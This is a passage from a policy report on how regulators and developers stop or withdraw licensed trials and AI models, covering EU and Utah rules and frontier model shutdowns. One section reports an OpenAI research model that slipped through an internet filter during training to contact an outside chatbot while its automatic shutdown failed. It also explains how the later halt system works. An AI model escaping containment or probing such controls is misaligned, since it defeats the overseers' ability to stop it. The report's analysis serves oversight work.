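|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to users | Not required by the exit provision | The firm tells customers that the service is ending and how to seek redress | The company warns users before the trial that their devices will stop working or have to be returned |
| Continued service | Allowed, but the waived rules apply again | Ends for new and existing customers | Ends, and the company collects or disables the devices |
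| Users' losses | After an early exit, the firm reports what it did to prevent harm | The firm compensates financial losses under the safeguards it had proposed | No specific rule |
| Data | The firm keeps its records for 24 months | The firm disposes of confidential data as the bank requires | No specific rule |
| Final report | Within 30 days | Within 30 days | No specific rule |

Missouri's rule on continued service helps users whose contracts outlast the test, such as insurance policyholders. But once the waiver ends, a firm whose product cannot comply with the ordinary rules must stop service or break the law. Malaysia's rule ends service completely, which is better for users if the product is harming them and worse if they depend on it. When a medicine's emergency use authorization ends, US law leaves the patient's doctor to decide whether to continue treatment.

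A firm can compensate users only if it has the money, and a firm that has just lost its license may have no income. If 10,000 customers are each owed $200, a start-up with $500,000 left can pay only a quarter of that. The authority therefore has to secure the money before the trial begins, as the British regulator did when it required extra capital from the firm that guaranteed home sales.

The rules on data also conflict. Missouri's approach preserves records that investigators may need to find out who was harmed, while Malaysia's protects the privacy of customers who may want a failed firm to delete those same records. An authority could reconcile the two by requiring the firm to hand over accident and complaint records before it deletes the rest.

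Missouri requires firms in its sandbox to file a final report listing harm to consumers, lawsuits and complaints. If a firm fails to file, the state takes the unusual step of barring both the firm and any company that later hires one of its leaders from the sandbox. Managers therefore can't avoid the duty by letting the firm collapse and starting another.

### Speed, investment and candor

The central banks in Didenko's slides gave license holders very different levels of protection. Sierra Leone's central bank could end a test for any reason. Singapore's could end one over a flaw whose risks outweighed the benefits, but only if the firm acknowledged that it could not fix the flaw in time, so a stubborn or overoptimistic firm could delay a stop. Singapore's could also end a test if the firm broke one of its conditions. Dutch supervisors could end or restrict a test if new facts emerged that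 would have led them to refuse it at the outset. The Dutch rule seems the best fit for an experimental license, since the holder loses only a permission it would never have received if the supervisors had known the facts.

Procedural protections for the license holder delay the authority most when the activity can continue until the procedure ends. Federal agencies recommended revoking China Telecom's licenses in April 2020, and the FCC did so in November 2021. It then allowed 60 days to discontinue service, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Revokes China Telecom America's Telecommunications Services Authority*. The company could operate for about 21 months after the government had called the risk unacceptable, even though there was no live hearing. Suspending the license first and holding a hearing promptly afterward avoids most of that delay. In *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979), the U.S.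 Supreme Court allowed this approach for road safety, upholding a Massachusetts law that suspended drivers' licenses before a hearing if they refused a breath test.

Too little protection for license holders can keep useful products out of a trial. Suppose a project costs $50 million and will bring in $60 million if the authority lets it finish. A 20% chance of an arbitrary revocation that wipes out all revenue cuts the expected revenue to $48 million, which is less than the project costs, so nobody should invest. But if the authority revokes licenses only for hazardous products, discouraging investment in those products does no harm. This is a reason to give license holders a hearing, which protects them against mistakes, but not compensation for every revocation, which would make the public insure dangerous products.

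The effect on reporting concerns regulators more directly, because they depend on license holders for evidence. Suppose a company's license is worth $50 million and only the company knows about a recent near miss. If reporting it brings a 20% chance of losing the license, reporting costs $10 million on average. If hiding it brings a 15% chance of being caught, losing the license and paying a $5 million fine, hiding it costs $8.25 million on average. A company that cares only about money will hide the near miss. If a fair hearing halved the chance of losing the license after an honest report, the average cost of reporting would fall to $5 million and the company would report. The authority could instead raise the fine for concealment, but the fine would have to exceed $16.7 million, about eight times what Cruise paid in total.

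## How do current rules for AI trials provide for stopping them?

Utah can end a company's AI trial at any time and for any reason, and the company has no property right that would entitle it to a hearing, whereas European authorities generally need a ground for ending a trial. Officials may still choose not to use a broad power to stop a trial. In April 2026, most members of Utah's medical licensing board called for suspending an AI system that renews prescriptions, but the officials who could have ordered the suspension refused the next day.

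### Two routes in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts most research and testing done before an AI system reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions (Article 2; the current wording is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)). A developer that wants to test a high-risk system on real people, such as one that screens job or loan applications, can either join a regulatory sandbox run by a national authority (Article 57) or run its own test outside a sandbox (Article 60).

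The EU amended the act in July 2026. The amendments postponed parts of it, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). They also extended real-world testing and access to sandboxes from August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. But Foxxe Labs' *EU AI Act Gets First Major Update* reports that each country now has until August 2, 2027, a year longer than before, to set up its first sandbox. Until then, a developer in a country without one may have only the second route. The main powers to stop a test were already in the original act.

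In a sandbox, the developer and the authority agree on a plan. The act sets no maximum term, but the term must suit the project's complexity and scale, and the authority can extend it. A developer that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith can't be fined under the act, a protection similar to a no-action letter but set by statute. The developer remains liable for any damage it causes.

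If a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights appears, the developer must mitigate it. The authority can suspend the testing or the developer's participation, temporarily or permanently, "if no effective mitigation is possible," according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*. The wording is unclear about whether that condition applies to both powers or only to suspending participation. If it applies to both, an authority could not pause testing even briefly while it worked out whether a proposed fix would succeed, which is when a suspension is most useful. The Emirati central bank's sandbox rules contain a similar condition, but the bank can override it.

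The European Commission must adopt more detailed common procedures for leaving and terminating a sandbox, according to its *Article 58* page. These include an exit report on the results, which a developer can later use as evidence that its product meets the ordinary requirements. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) reports that the Commission drafted the rules in 2025 but had not adopted them by April 2026. It also warns that developers might choose the countries with the least strict sandboxes.

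### Testing outside a sandbox

Under Article 60, the developer submits a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the developer can treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. The test may last six months, and the developer can extend it by another six by notifying the authority in advance and explaining why it needs more time. By default, then, the test can continue until the end of the first year, when it has to stop.

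Participants must normally give informed consent. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask for the immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data. No other license in this record gives each user such a clear right to leave. Withdrawal and deletion could also remove evidence, because people who feel that the system has harmed them are most likely to leave. A developer could keep an anonymous count of withdrawals and any reasons participants choose to give.

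The system's predictions and decisions must also be reversible, which limits the harm from a mistake. After a serious incident, such as a death or serious damage to someone's health, the developer must mitigate the problem immediately. If it can't, it must suspend the test until it can, or end the test. It must also have a procedure for promptly recalling the system. The developer generally has 15 days after becoming aware of a serious incident to report it to the authority, or 10 days for a death. The authority may therefore learn of a hazard well after the developer should have acted on it.

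Article 76 lets the authority suspend or terminate the test, or require changes to it, if the authority learns of a serious incident or has other grounds to believe the developer is not meeting the conditions. It doesn't have to prove that the system caused the incident. This low standard suits a suspension, but it also applies to termination, as it does under California's rules for driverless cars. The authority must explain its grounds and how the developer can challenge them, and inform the authorities of other countries where the developer has tested the system. Article 60 offers no protection from fines.

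For real-world tests inside a sandbox, the market surveillance authority checks the Article 60 conditions too, but it can waive the time limit.

These rules have applied only since August 2026, so few tests can have started, let alone ended early. The public might not hear of a stopped test. The EU's database records when a test outside a sandbox is suspended or terminated, but the public can see the entry only if the developer consents. In a sandbox, the authority must inform the Commission's AI Office of a suspension, and the exit report becomes public only if both the authority and the developer agree. Other developers could therefore fail to learn from a stopped test, as they can with the British financial sandbox.

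### How Utah relaxes its rules

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signs contracts called regulatory mitigation agreements, in which the state waives or adjusts a particular rule for one company's product. The agency that enforces the rule must also sign. For medical products, that is usually the state's licensing division.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office may grant up to two 12-month extensions if the company requests them. Without an extension, the relief lapses. The office can also remove a company immediately for breaking the law or the agreement, according to its *Understanding Utah’s AI Sandbox*.

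When the relief ends, the ordinary rule applies again, and a company whose AI kept issuing prescriptions would be practicing medicine without a license. Ending the relief therefore stops the activity itself, which ending Upstart's and Payactiv's exemptions did not do.

Patients can still sue. Companies must carry insurance that covers errors by the AI, or set aside their own funds, before they enroll anyone.

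### Nolla Health's acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah let an AI system from Nolla Health diagnose acne and issue new prescriptions for it. The system can prescribe only from a short list of creams and other topical treatments, and it must turn away or refer several groups, including minors, pregnant women and people with severe acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterward for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

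The table shows how likely the reviewers are to see at least one serious error at each stage, if such errors affect one patient in 100 or one in 1,000. It assumes one prescription per patient, a 10% sample in the last stage, and reviewers who recognize every error they see.

| Stage | Patients reviewed | If 1 in 100 | If 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before the prescription goes out | 100 | 63% | 10% |
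| Review afterward | 400 | 98% | 33% |
| Sampling, for each 1,000 patients treated | 100 | 63% | 10% |

The first stage can reveal mistakes but should cause little harm, because a physician can stop a bad prescription. Its results can't show how patients would fare without that check. In the second stage, a wrong prescription can reach the patient before anyone notices, but someone will eventually review it. In the third, nobody reviews nine out of ten prescriptions unless a patient complains or something else draws attention to them.

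Reviewers also see mainly the information the AI has collected. If a patient doesn't mention a pregnancy, or a photograph doesn't show the worst of a rash, the physician may make the same mistake as the software, and the case will be recorded as agreement. Following up with patients a few weeks later would catch some of these cases.

This amount of evidence seems reasonable for acne creams. The worst likely outcomes are skin irritation, an allergic reaction or a delay in diagnosing another condition, and patients can usually stop the treatment themselves. The same 500 patients would be far too few for a drug that could kill one user in 1,000.

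### What would move Nolla back a stage

The office describes the review differently from Bruce. In its description, two independent physicians approve each prescription in the first stage and a sample of at least 10% each month in the last. To leave the first stage, a pilot must show, across hundreds of cases, at least 95% agreement between the AI and physicians and no missed "hard stops" (rules that exclude unsuitable patients).

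If the agreement test covered only 100 cases, an AI with a true agreement rate of 90% would pass about 6% of the time, and one with a true rate of 95% would fail 38% of the time. The requirement about hard stops is weak if few patients in the sample belong to an excluded group. Using invented patients who should trigger each rule would test the hard stops better, and the office plans to have outside auditors stress-test the safeguards.

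The office also requires the company to report a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach within 24 hours. Any such event immediately pauses the AI's independent prescribing and returns every case to a physician. This is the best-designed exit condition among these AI trials because it takes effect without a hearing or a decision about blame, and patients can still get treatment in the meantime.

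The rule does not cover gradual decline, though. If agreement fell from 97% to 90% after a software update, without any severe event, none of the three triggers would apply. A missed benchmark keeps a company from advancing, but the office doesn't say it would return a company to an earlier stage. The office would have to negotiate a change or threaten to end the agreement.

Writing an automatic return to full review into the safety protocol matters more for Nolla than for Utah's earlier pilots because the contracts allocate power differently. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the contract with Nolla, makes the company's safety protocol binding and requires every party to sign any amendment to it. The office can therefore enforce an automatic return only to the extent that the signed protocol provides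 for one. Without such a clause, Nolla could refuse to go back a stage, and the office could then only end the trial.

Nolla's 12 months began when it made the product available and notified the office. The company can't use its terms of service to disclaim liability for medical harm.

### The earlier pilot for prescription renewals

Utah's first AI prescribing pilot, with the company Doctronic, covers renewals of existing prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs. The parties signed the contract in October 2025, although it is still titled the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Its term began at signing, so any time spent preparing for launch shortened the trial. The first term ended in October 2026, and the pilot could continue only if the company requested, and the office granted,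 a single extension of up to 12 months.

Physicians were to review renewals for the first 250 patients in advance and for the next 1,000 afterward, then check 5–10% each month. The agreement lists what the company must measure at each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but it doesn't set the results the company must achieve or include a rule for moving back a phase. It does require Doctronic to follow any other safeguards the office prescribes, so the office could probably order a return to full review without the company's consent. The equivalent clause in Nolla's contract covers only safeguards set out in the agreement.

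Either the office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time for any reason, and the company's protection stops when it receives notice. The company must report any harm, lawsuits and complaints within 30 days of the end date. Patients get no notice period, so someone whose blood pressure pills were about to run out would not have time to find a doctor, though someone who had just received a 90-day supply would.

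The medical board's complaint concerned this pilot. In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the agreement only afterward. The state replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) that the program was already operating safely because a physician was still approving every renewal, and that the board's role was advisory.

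The state had the better argument about the immediate danger. As long as a physician checks every renewal, a suspension prevents little harm and delays the evidence the state needs. But the board was also worried about the AI renewing prescriptions on its own, and the agreement's lack of numerical standards supports that concern. A refusal to suspend would have been more convincing if the state had published the result Doctronic had to achieve before advancing.

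Over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. So the AI recommended renewal and the physician disagreed in about 6.5% of all cases. A disagreement doesn't mean the patient was in danger, and the reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic, so the state began an independent review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page rates the incidents it reports as minor to moderate. It also reports weaknesses that testers found when they tried to make the system fail. In mid-2026 Doctronic was still in the first phase.

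An agreement rate of 91% would not have met the standards Utah has since set for other companies. Nolla must reach 95%. Another renewal pilot must exceed 98% over its first 250 requests and 99% over the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

The office has also tightened Doctronic's terms. At first, 250 prescriptions of any kind, little more than one for each drug on the list, were enough to finish the first phase. Now each group of medications must reach 250 separately, and the office must approve the move to the next phase. The office also removed butalbital, a sedative in headache pills that can cause dependence, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms but can also cause dangerous ones. These changes reduced the risk without stopping the trial and answered part of the board's criticism.

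Utah may write permanent rules before the Nolla trial is over. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law on clinical AI that the office posted on November 24, 2026, for the 2027 legislative session. The draft distinguishes three kinds of system: those that act only after a clinician decides, those that act first under an approved protocol, and those that treat patients without meaningful review. Review counts as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates each output for the particular patient before it reaches them. Only Nolla's first stage would meet that definition. The legislature normally finishes its session in March, and Nolla's first term runs until at least October 2027, so lawmakers could vote without evidence from the later stages, which matter most. The office calls the draft provisional and has asked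 for comments.

### Texas and the proposed federal program

Texas created its AI sandbox in the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The state's Department of Information Resources can let a company test an AI system for up to 36 months, or longer for good cause, without a license or other authorization that state law normally requires. Companies report every quarter on performance, risks and consumer feedback.

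During a test in Texas, the attorney general and state agencies can't punish a company for breaking a rule that the program has waived. An agency or the state's AI council can recommend removing a company whose system poses an "undue risk" to public safety or welfare, or violates federal law or a state law that still applies. The department then decides. An "undue risk" can include a hazard that breaks no rule. But Texas doesn't have Utah's automatic return to human review, and a quarterly report could arrive three months after a problem starts.

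State programs can relax only state rules. Utah's agreements, for example, do not affect the FDA's authority over medical software. Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025 to create a federal program, but the bill remains a proposal. It would offer AI developers temporary waivers of federal regulations for up to ten years, according to the health law firm Hooper Lundy. Under the bill as introduced, each waiver would last two years, and a company could renew it four times.

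Ten years is a long trial for software that its developer may replace within months. Agencies could end the trial at any of the four renewals, but they might extend it each time, as British ministers have done with e-scooter trials. Utah's three-year limit forces a decision much sooner.

### Who can stop each trial

The table leaves out the SANDBOX Act because it is not law.

| Trial | Who can stop it | Ground | How fast | When the term ends |
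|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU sandbox | The national authority | A significant risk, possibly only if no effective mitigation exists | No deadline | The test ends unless the authority extends it |
| EU test outside a sandbox | The developer | A serious incident that it can't mitigate | Immediately | The test ends after six months, or after 12 if the developer gives notice |
| | The market surveillance authority | A serious incident, or signs of a breach of the conditions | No deadline | |
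| Nolla in Utah | The state office | Any reason | At any time | The relief lapses unless the office extends it |
| | Automatic return to full physician review | A severe adverse event, critical failure or data breach | Immediately, with a report within 24 hours | |
| Doctronic in Utah | The state office or the company | Any reason | On notice | The relief lapses unless the office extends it |
| Texas sandbox | The Department of Information Resources | Undue risk, or breach of a law that still applies | No deadline | The protection ends after 36 months at most, unless the department finds good cause to extend it |

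Almost all of these powers apply to a particular use of AI. A Utah agreement covers one company, one product and one set of tasks, and the EU's real-world tests cover systems with a defined high-risk purpose. A defined task makes a trial easier to judge, because a physician can say, for example, whether an acne prescription was right. A general-purpose model has no such task, and thousands of products may depend on it. If a fault in the model led Utah to end a medical pilot, the AI would stop writing prescriptions in Utah, but the developer could keep selling the same model to everyone else.

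## Can a frontier AI model be withdrawn after release?

A developer can withdraw a frontier AI model within a day if every copy runs on computers it controls. Cloud companies and governments also run copies of some models, and the developer may need their help to withdraw those copies. A developer can't withdraw a model once it has published the weights, which are the numbers learned in training that anyone needs to run a copy.

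In *Deployment corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams expected that tests before release would miss some dangers, and that people would make released models more capable by connecting them to new tools. A developer might therefore have to restrict or withdraw a model that customers already relied on. The paper lists five corrections: blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing functions, prohibiting certain uses, and shutting the model down. The first four resemble the restrictions that California can impose on driverless cars. A shutdown resembles a suspension if the developer takes the model off the market until an independent review clears it, and a revocation if the developer destroys it.

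### What each form of release leaves possible

| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | Remaining exits |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's servers, for the public | The developer | All, from blocking one user to full shutdown |
| A cloud partner's servers | The partner, and the developer if it has kept control of access | All, if the partner cooperates |
| A government customer's own network | Often only the customer | Those the customer accepts |
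| Inside the developer's own company | The developer | All |
| Anyone's computer, from downloaded weights | Each person who holds a copy | Removing official downloads, and rules that bind law-abiding users |

A developer can also withdraw a model from one channel and keep it available in another. When OpenAI removed several models from ChatGPT in February 2026, other companies' software could still use them through OpenAI's programming interface (API), as the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* explains. An authority that orders a withdrawal therefore has to specify which channels the order covers.

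O'Brien and colleagues urged developers to keep control over access and to take particular care when a partner holds the model's weights. If a government runs a copy on a closed network, the developer may be unable to switch it off remotely. The government can stop using the model, but may also depend on it. In February 2026, President Trump ordered US agencies to stop using tools from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase them out. Anthropic challenged the order in a lawsuit that was still under way in June, according to Sekulich (2026), *Anthropic suspends new AI tools over US government security concerns*.

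For models with downloadable weights, O'Brien and colleagues considered the corrections they proposed largely unenforceable. In 2022 Meta took down the public demonstration of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it invented facts, but people could still download the weights. A developer can delete the official download, and a government can forbid companies to use the model. Both steps mainly affect people who follow the law, who are not the people most likely to misuse the model. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model of a technology that a firm can never scale back fits published weights almost exactly. The case for caution has to be made before release, because the copies cannot be recalled even if later evidence shows that the model is hazardous.

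Published weights can also force developers to withdraw other models. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, someone leaks the weights of a capable model, and people use it to write attacks that defeat the safeguards on a stronger model. The stronger model's developer has to withdraw it, while the leaked model stays in circulation.

### National blocks

Italy was the first Western country to block a leading chatbot. On March 31, 2023, its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. Eleven days earlier, the Garante had received a report of a breach affecting ChatGPT conversations and subscribers' payment information, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. After the order, OpenAI stopped offering ChatGPT in Italy.

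In April the regulator gave OpenAI until the end of the month to meet a list of requirements. They covered telling people how the company used their data, respecting the rights of users and non-users, and establishing a legal basis for training on personal data (Garante, *ChatGPT*, 2023). OpenAI said it had met the conditions, and ChatGPT returned on April 28, as Fortune (2023) reported. The regulator continued its inquiry afterward, according to The Decoder (2023).

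The order worked well as a suspension because it specified the faults, a deadline and how OpenAI could get the suspension lifted. But OpenAI could correct most of those faults by changing its notices, forms and settings. A dangerous ability in the model itself would probably take longer than four weeks to remove, and the regulator would find it harder to verify the removal.

In January 2025 the Garante ordered a block on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, whose developer had told the regulator that European law did not apply to it. South Korea's privacy regulator got the company to suspend new downloads of the app in the country from February 15 to April 28, but people who already had it could keep using it. DeepSeek had published the weights of its main model in January, so neither country's measures affected copies that people ran themselves.

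In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Both countries restored access within about three weeks, after receiving assurances about safeguards. A national block protects users in that country from harm by the chatbot, but it gives people there much less protection from users abroad, who could still make a fake image of a Malaysian, for example.

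### The order against Fable 5

A government has much more power over a developer in its own territory. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the US government used export controls to order the company to suspend access, according to The Next Web's *US government orders Anthropic to kill Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The order also covered Mythos 5, a less restricted version that Anthropic had offered only to selected customers. Q Radio quotes the order as applying to every foreign national, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff.

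Anthropic disabled both models for all customers the same day and kept its other models running. The government had ordered a restriction on certain users, the mildest kind of correction on O'Brien and colleagues' list. The restriction became a full shutdown, presumably because Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality. Developers find it especially hard to identify people who reach a model through another company's product. An authority that wants milder options than a shutdown therefore has to make sure in advance that the developer knows enough about its users.

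The two sides disagreed about the reason. Anthropic said the government had given no specific details, and blamed a misunderstanding over a narrow "jailbreak", a method of getting around a model's restrictions. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science council, wrote that a trusted partner had reported a jailbreak and that Anthropic had refused to fix it. The Hacker News (2026), which quotes Sacks, also cites a report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access. People close to the matter told The Irish Times (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026) that agencies in the same department had tested Fable and approved its launch days before.

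That approval doesn't prove the order wrong. A jailbreak discovered later would be new evidence, and suspending a three-day-old product is less disruptive than suspending an established one. The order's form is harder to defend. The government had not licensed Fable, so it had no license to suspend and no exit condition to apply. By Anthropic's account, the order listed no fault the company could correct, much like the Arizona governor's letter to Uber. Anthropic was nevertheless selling a successor, Fable 5.2, by November.

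### Two withdrawals by OpenAI

Companies withdraw models more often than governments do. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Friday, April 25, 2025. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence:

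1. Before release, automated tests looked good and a small group of trial users liked the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.
2. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which reduced the harm quickly.
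3. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI could withdraw the update this fast because it had a working earlier version and nobody had built much around an update that was three days old. Microsoft withdrew Tay, a chatbot that began producing abusive messages in 2016, after 16 hours. O'Brien and colleagues warned that companies would be less willing to withdraw models once many other products depended on them.

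The second withdrawal tested that prediction. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. The next day, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) reported that many users were very unhappy. Paying customers got GPT-4o back within days. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* says that OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, while a Gizmodo article quoted in Language Log's *Large Language Pal restored* gives the figure as 72 hours.

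OpenAI's second attempt to withdraw GPT-4o was slower. It added some of what those users missed to newer models, and on January 29, 2026, it announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on February 13. By then only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, according to OpenAI (2026). Business customers could keep using it in their customized chatbots until April 3, and OpenAI left it available through the API for the time being.

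OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product, so its decision to restore the model is weak evidence of what it would do about a serious hazard. But many of the people who wanted GPT-4o back were attached to its warmth, and OpenAI had already named emotional over-reliance as a danger of the sycophantic update. If attachment is part of the harm, the users most at risk may also protest hardest against a withdrawal, a difficulty that robotaxis don't have.

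### Halting training and internal use

A developer has more freedom to stop a model that the public doesn't use yet. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model was answering questions in a training run that was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the internet address filter and contacted an outside chatbot. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

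OpenAI dates the resulting pause from September 20 to October 1. It seems to have stopped only the affected run at first, and it announced the wider halt on September 25. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the pause covered training, evaluation and tool use by OpenAI's most capable models, and was to last until the company had verified the repair and attacked the system to look for other gaps. Most of the work was suspended temporarily, but the model that had escaped did not return, and OpenAI planned to train a new one from scratch.

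OpenAI set the conditions for resuming training and decided when it had met them. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) notes that this was the company's second halt in three months. Waymo also assessed its own repair before returning to freeways in July 2026, and the problem came back.

In November OpenAI described a new halt system, Control Room. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works. To stop a research job, a monitor sends the job's identifier to Control Room, which marks the job as terminated. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and rejects the request. This takes up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software rejects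 every request, so jobs stop by default.

The 35 seconds are counted from when the instruction arrives. With the same monitor, a working Control Room would have ended the September run after about 15 minutes instead of nearly three hours, and most of those 15 minutes would have been spent noticing the problem. A halt also can't undo what an agent has already done on other people's computers.

OpenAI's *Control Room* limits the system to research. Public services run on a separate, more centralized system, which OpenAI says it can also take down in an emergency. Stopping a research job mostly affects the developer, but a public service has to keep answering its users or leave them without it. This is one reason the 2025 rollback took a day.

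OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, treats research, use by employees and public release as separate stages. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Stopping a model between stages is much less disruptive than withdrawing it later, because customers don't lose anything they already have. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused its staff's access to one model after seeing failures that its tests had missed. In September, the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

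### A hospital loses its model overnight

In an invented example, a hospital receives 1,000 messages a day from patients, 30 of them urgent. An AI model sorts them so that nurses see the urgent ones first. One night the developer shuts the model down. The hospital has three people who can each sort 200 messages a day by hand, so 400 go unread on the first day. After five days the backlog is 2,000 messages, about 60 of them urgent, and a new message waits more than three days before anyone opens it.

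Suppose the hospital had instead tested an older model from another company as a fallback. This model is less reliable, so the hospital has it refer 400 doubtful messages a day to staff, which three people can handle without a backlog. The fallback may still miss some urgent messages, so the hospital needs to test it before the emergency.

A staged withdrawal would also help. With ten days' notice, the hospital could borrow two more people and sort everything by hand, but the hazard would continue for those ten days. If the model misjudges patients' messages, the hospital should stop using it at once. If criminals use the model to write malicious software, the developer could cut off the public and keep serving the hospital. O'Brien and colleagues used such an exception for safety-critical customers in one scenario, but rejected it in the scenario with the leaked model because attackers might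 have broken into the exempt customers' accounts.

Fallbacks also reduce how much evidence an authority needs before stopping a service. In the earlier example, users' dependence on a service raised the threshold for stopping from 10% to 18%. If fallbacks removed the extra loss caused by that dependence and preserved half of the ordinary benefit, the threshold would drop to about 5%. An authority that requires customers in critical services to have a fallback can therefore justify acting earlier.

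Preparation for the loss of a model has lagged behind the systems for halting one. O'Brien and colleagues recommended in 2023 that developers define fallbacks for customers and write the possibility of a shutdown into contracts. When Anthropic disabled its two models in June 2026, the sudden loss frustrated cybersecurity and technology customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, responded by advising companies to start planning for the loss of a model and consider spreading their work across several.

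A second model from the same developer is the easiest fallback to arrange, but it may share the first one's fault, and an order against the company could stop both. A competitor's model avoids these problems, but the competitor could run out of computing capacity if too many customers switched at once. The hospital could also keep a downloaded model on its own computers, where no developer could switch it off. If that model had a dangerous fault, the hospital itself would have to discover it and stop using the model.

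## What exit terms could a provisional approval of frontier AI contain?

No Western government requires a developer to get approval before releasing a frontier AI model. China comes closest. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) normally require a company to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering a chatbot to the public. The authorities can order the company to suspend the service if it refuses to correct a violation or if the violation is serious. But the assessment mainly covers prohibited content, and the rules don't apply to a model that a company uses only internally.

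Developers in the United States and Europe do not need permission to release a model. An authority that wants to stop one therefore needs some other power, such as the export controls that the US government used against Fable 5.

### What authorities can do after an incident

Three US states have passed laws on frontier AI. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must then publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes similar duties but allows 15 days to report an incident.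 Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws let a state find out what went wrong and punish a developer that breaks the rules, but they don't create a permission that the state could restrict or revoke. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer that New York's law covers. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that rich technology firms treat such fines as a budget item, while a drug company has a strong reason to comply because it can't sell a drug until the regulator approves it.

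The European Commission has stronger powers. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can request that the provider of a general-purpose model reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher. This power is the nearest thing in Western law to an exit condition for a frontier model. But the model stays on sale until the Commission acts, and the provider has no deadline for persuading the Commission that the model should stay on sale.

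Companies have also made voluntary promises. According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it.

### Bills in Congress

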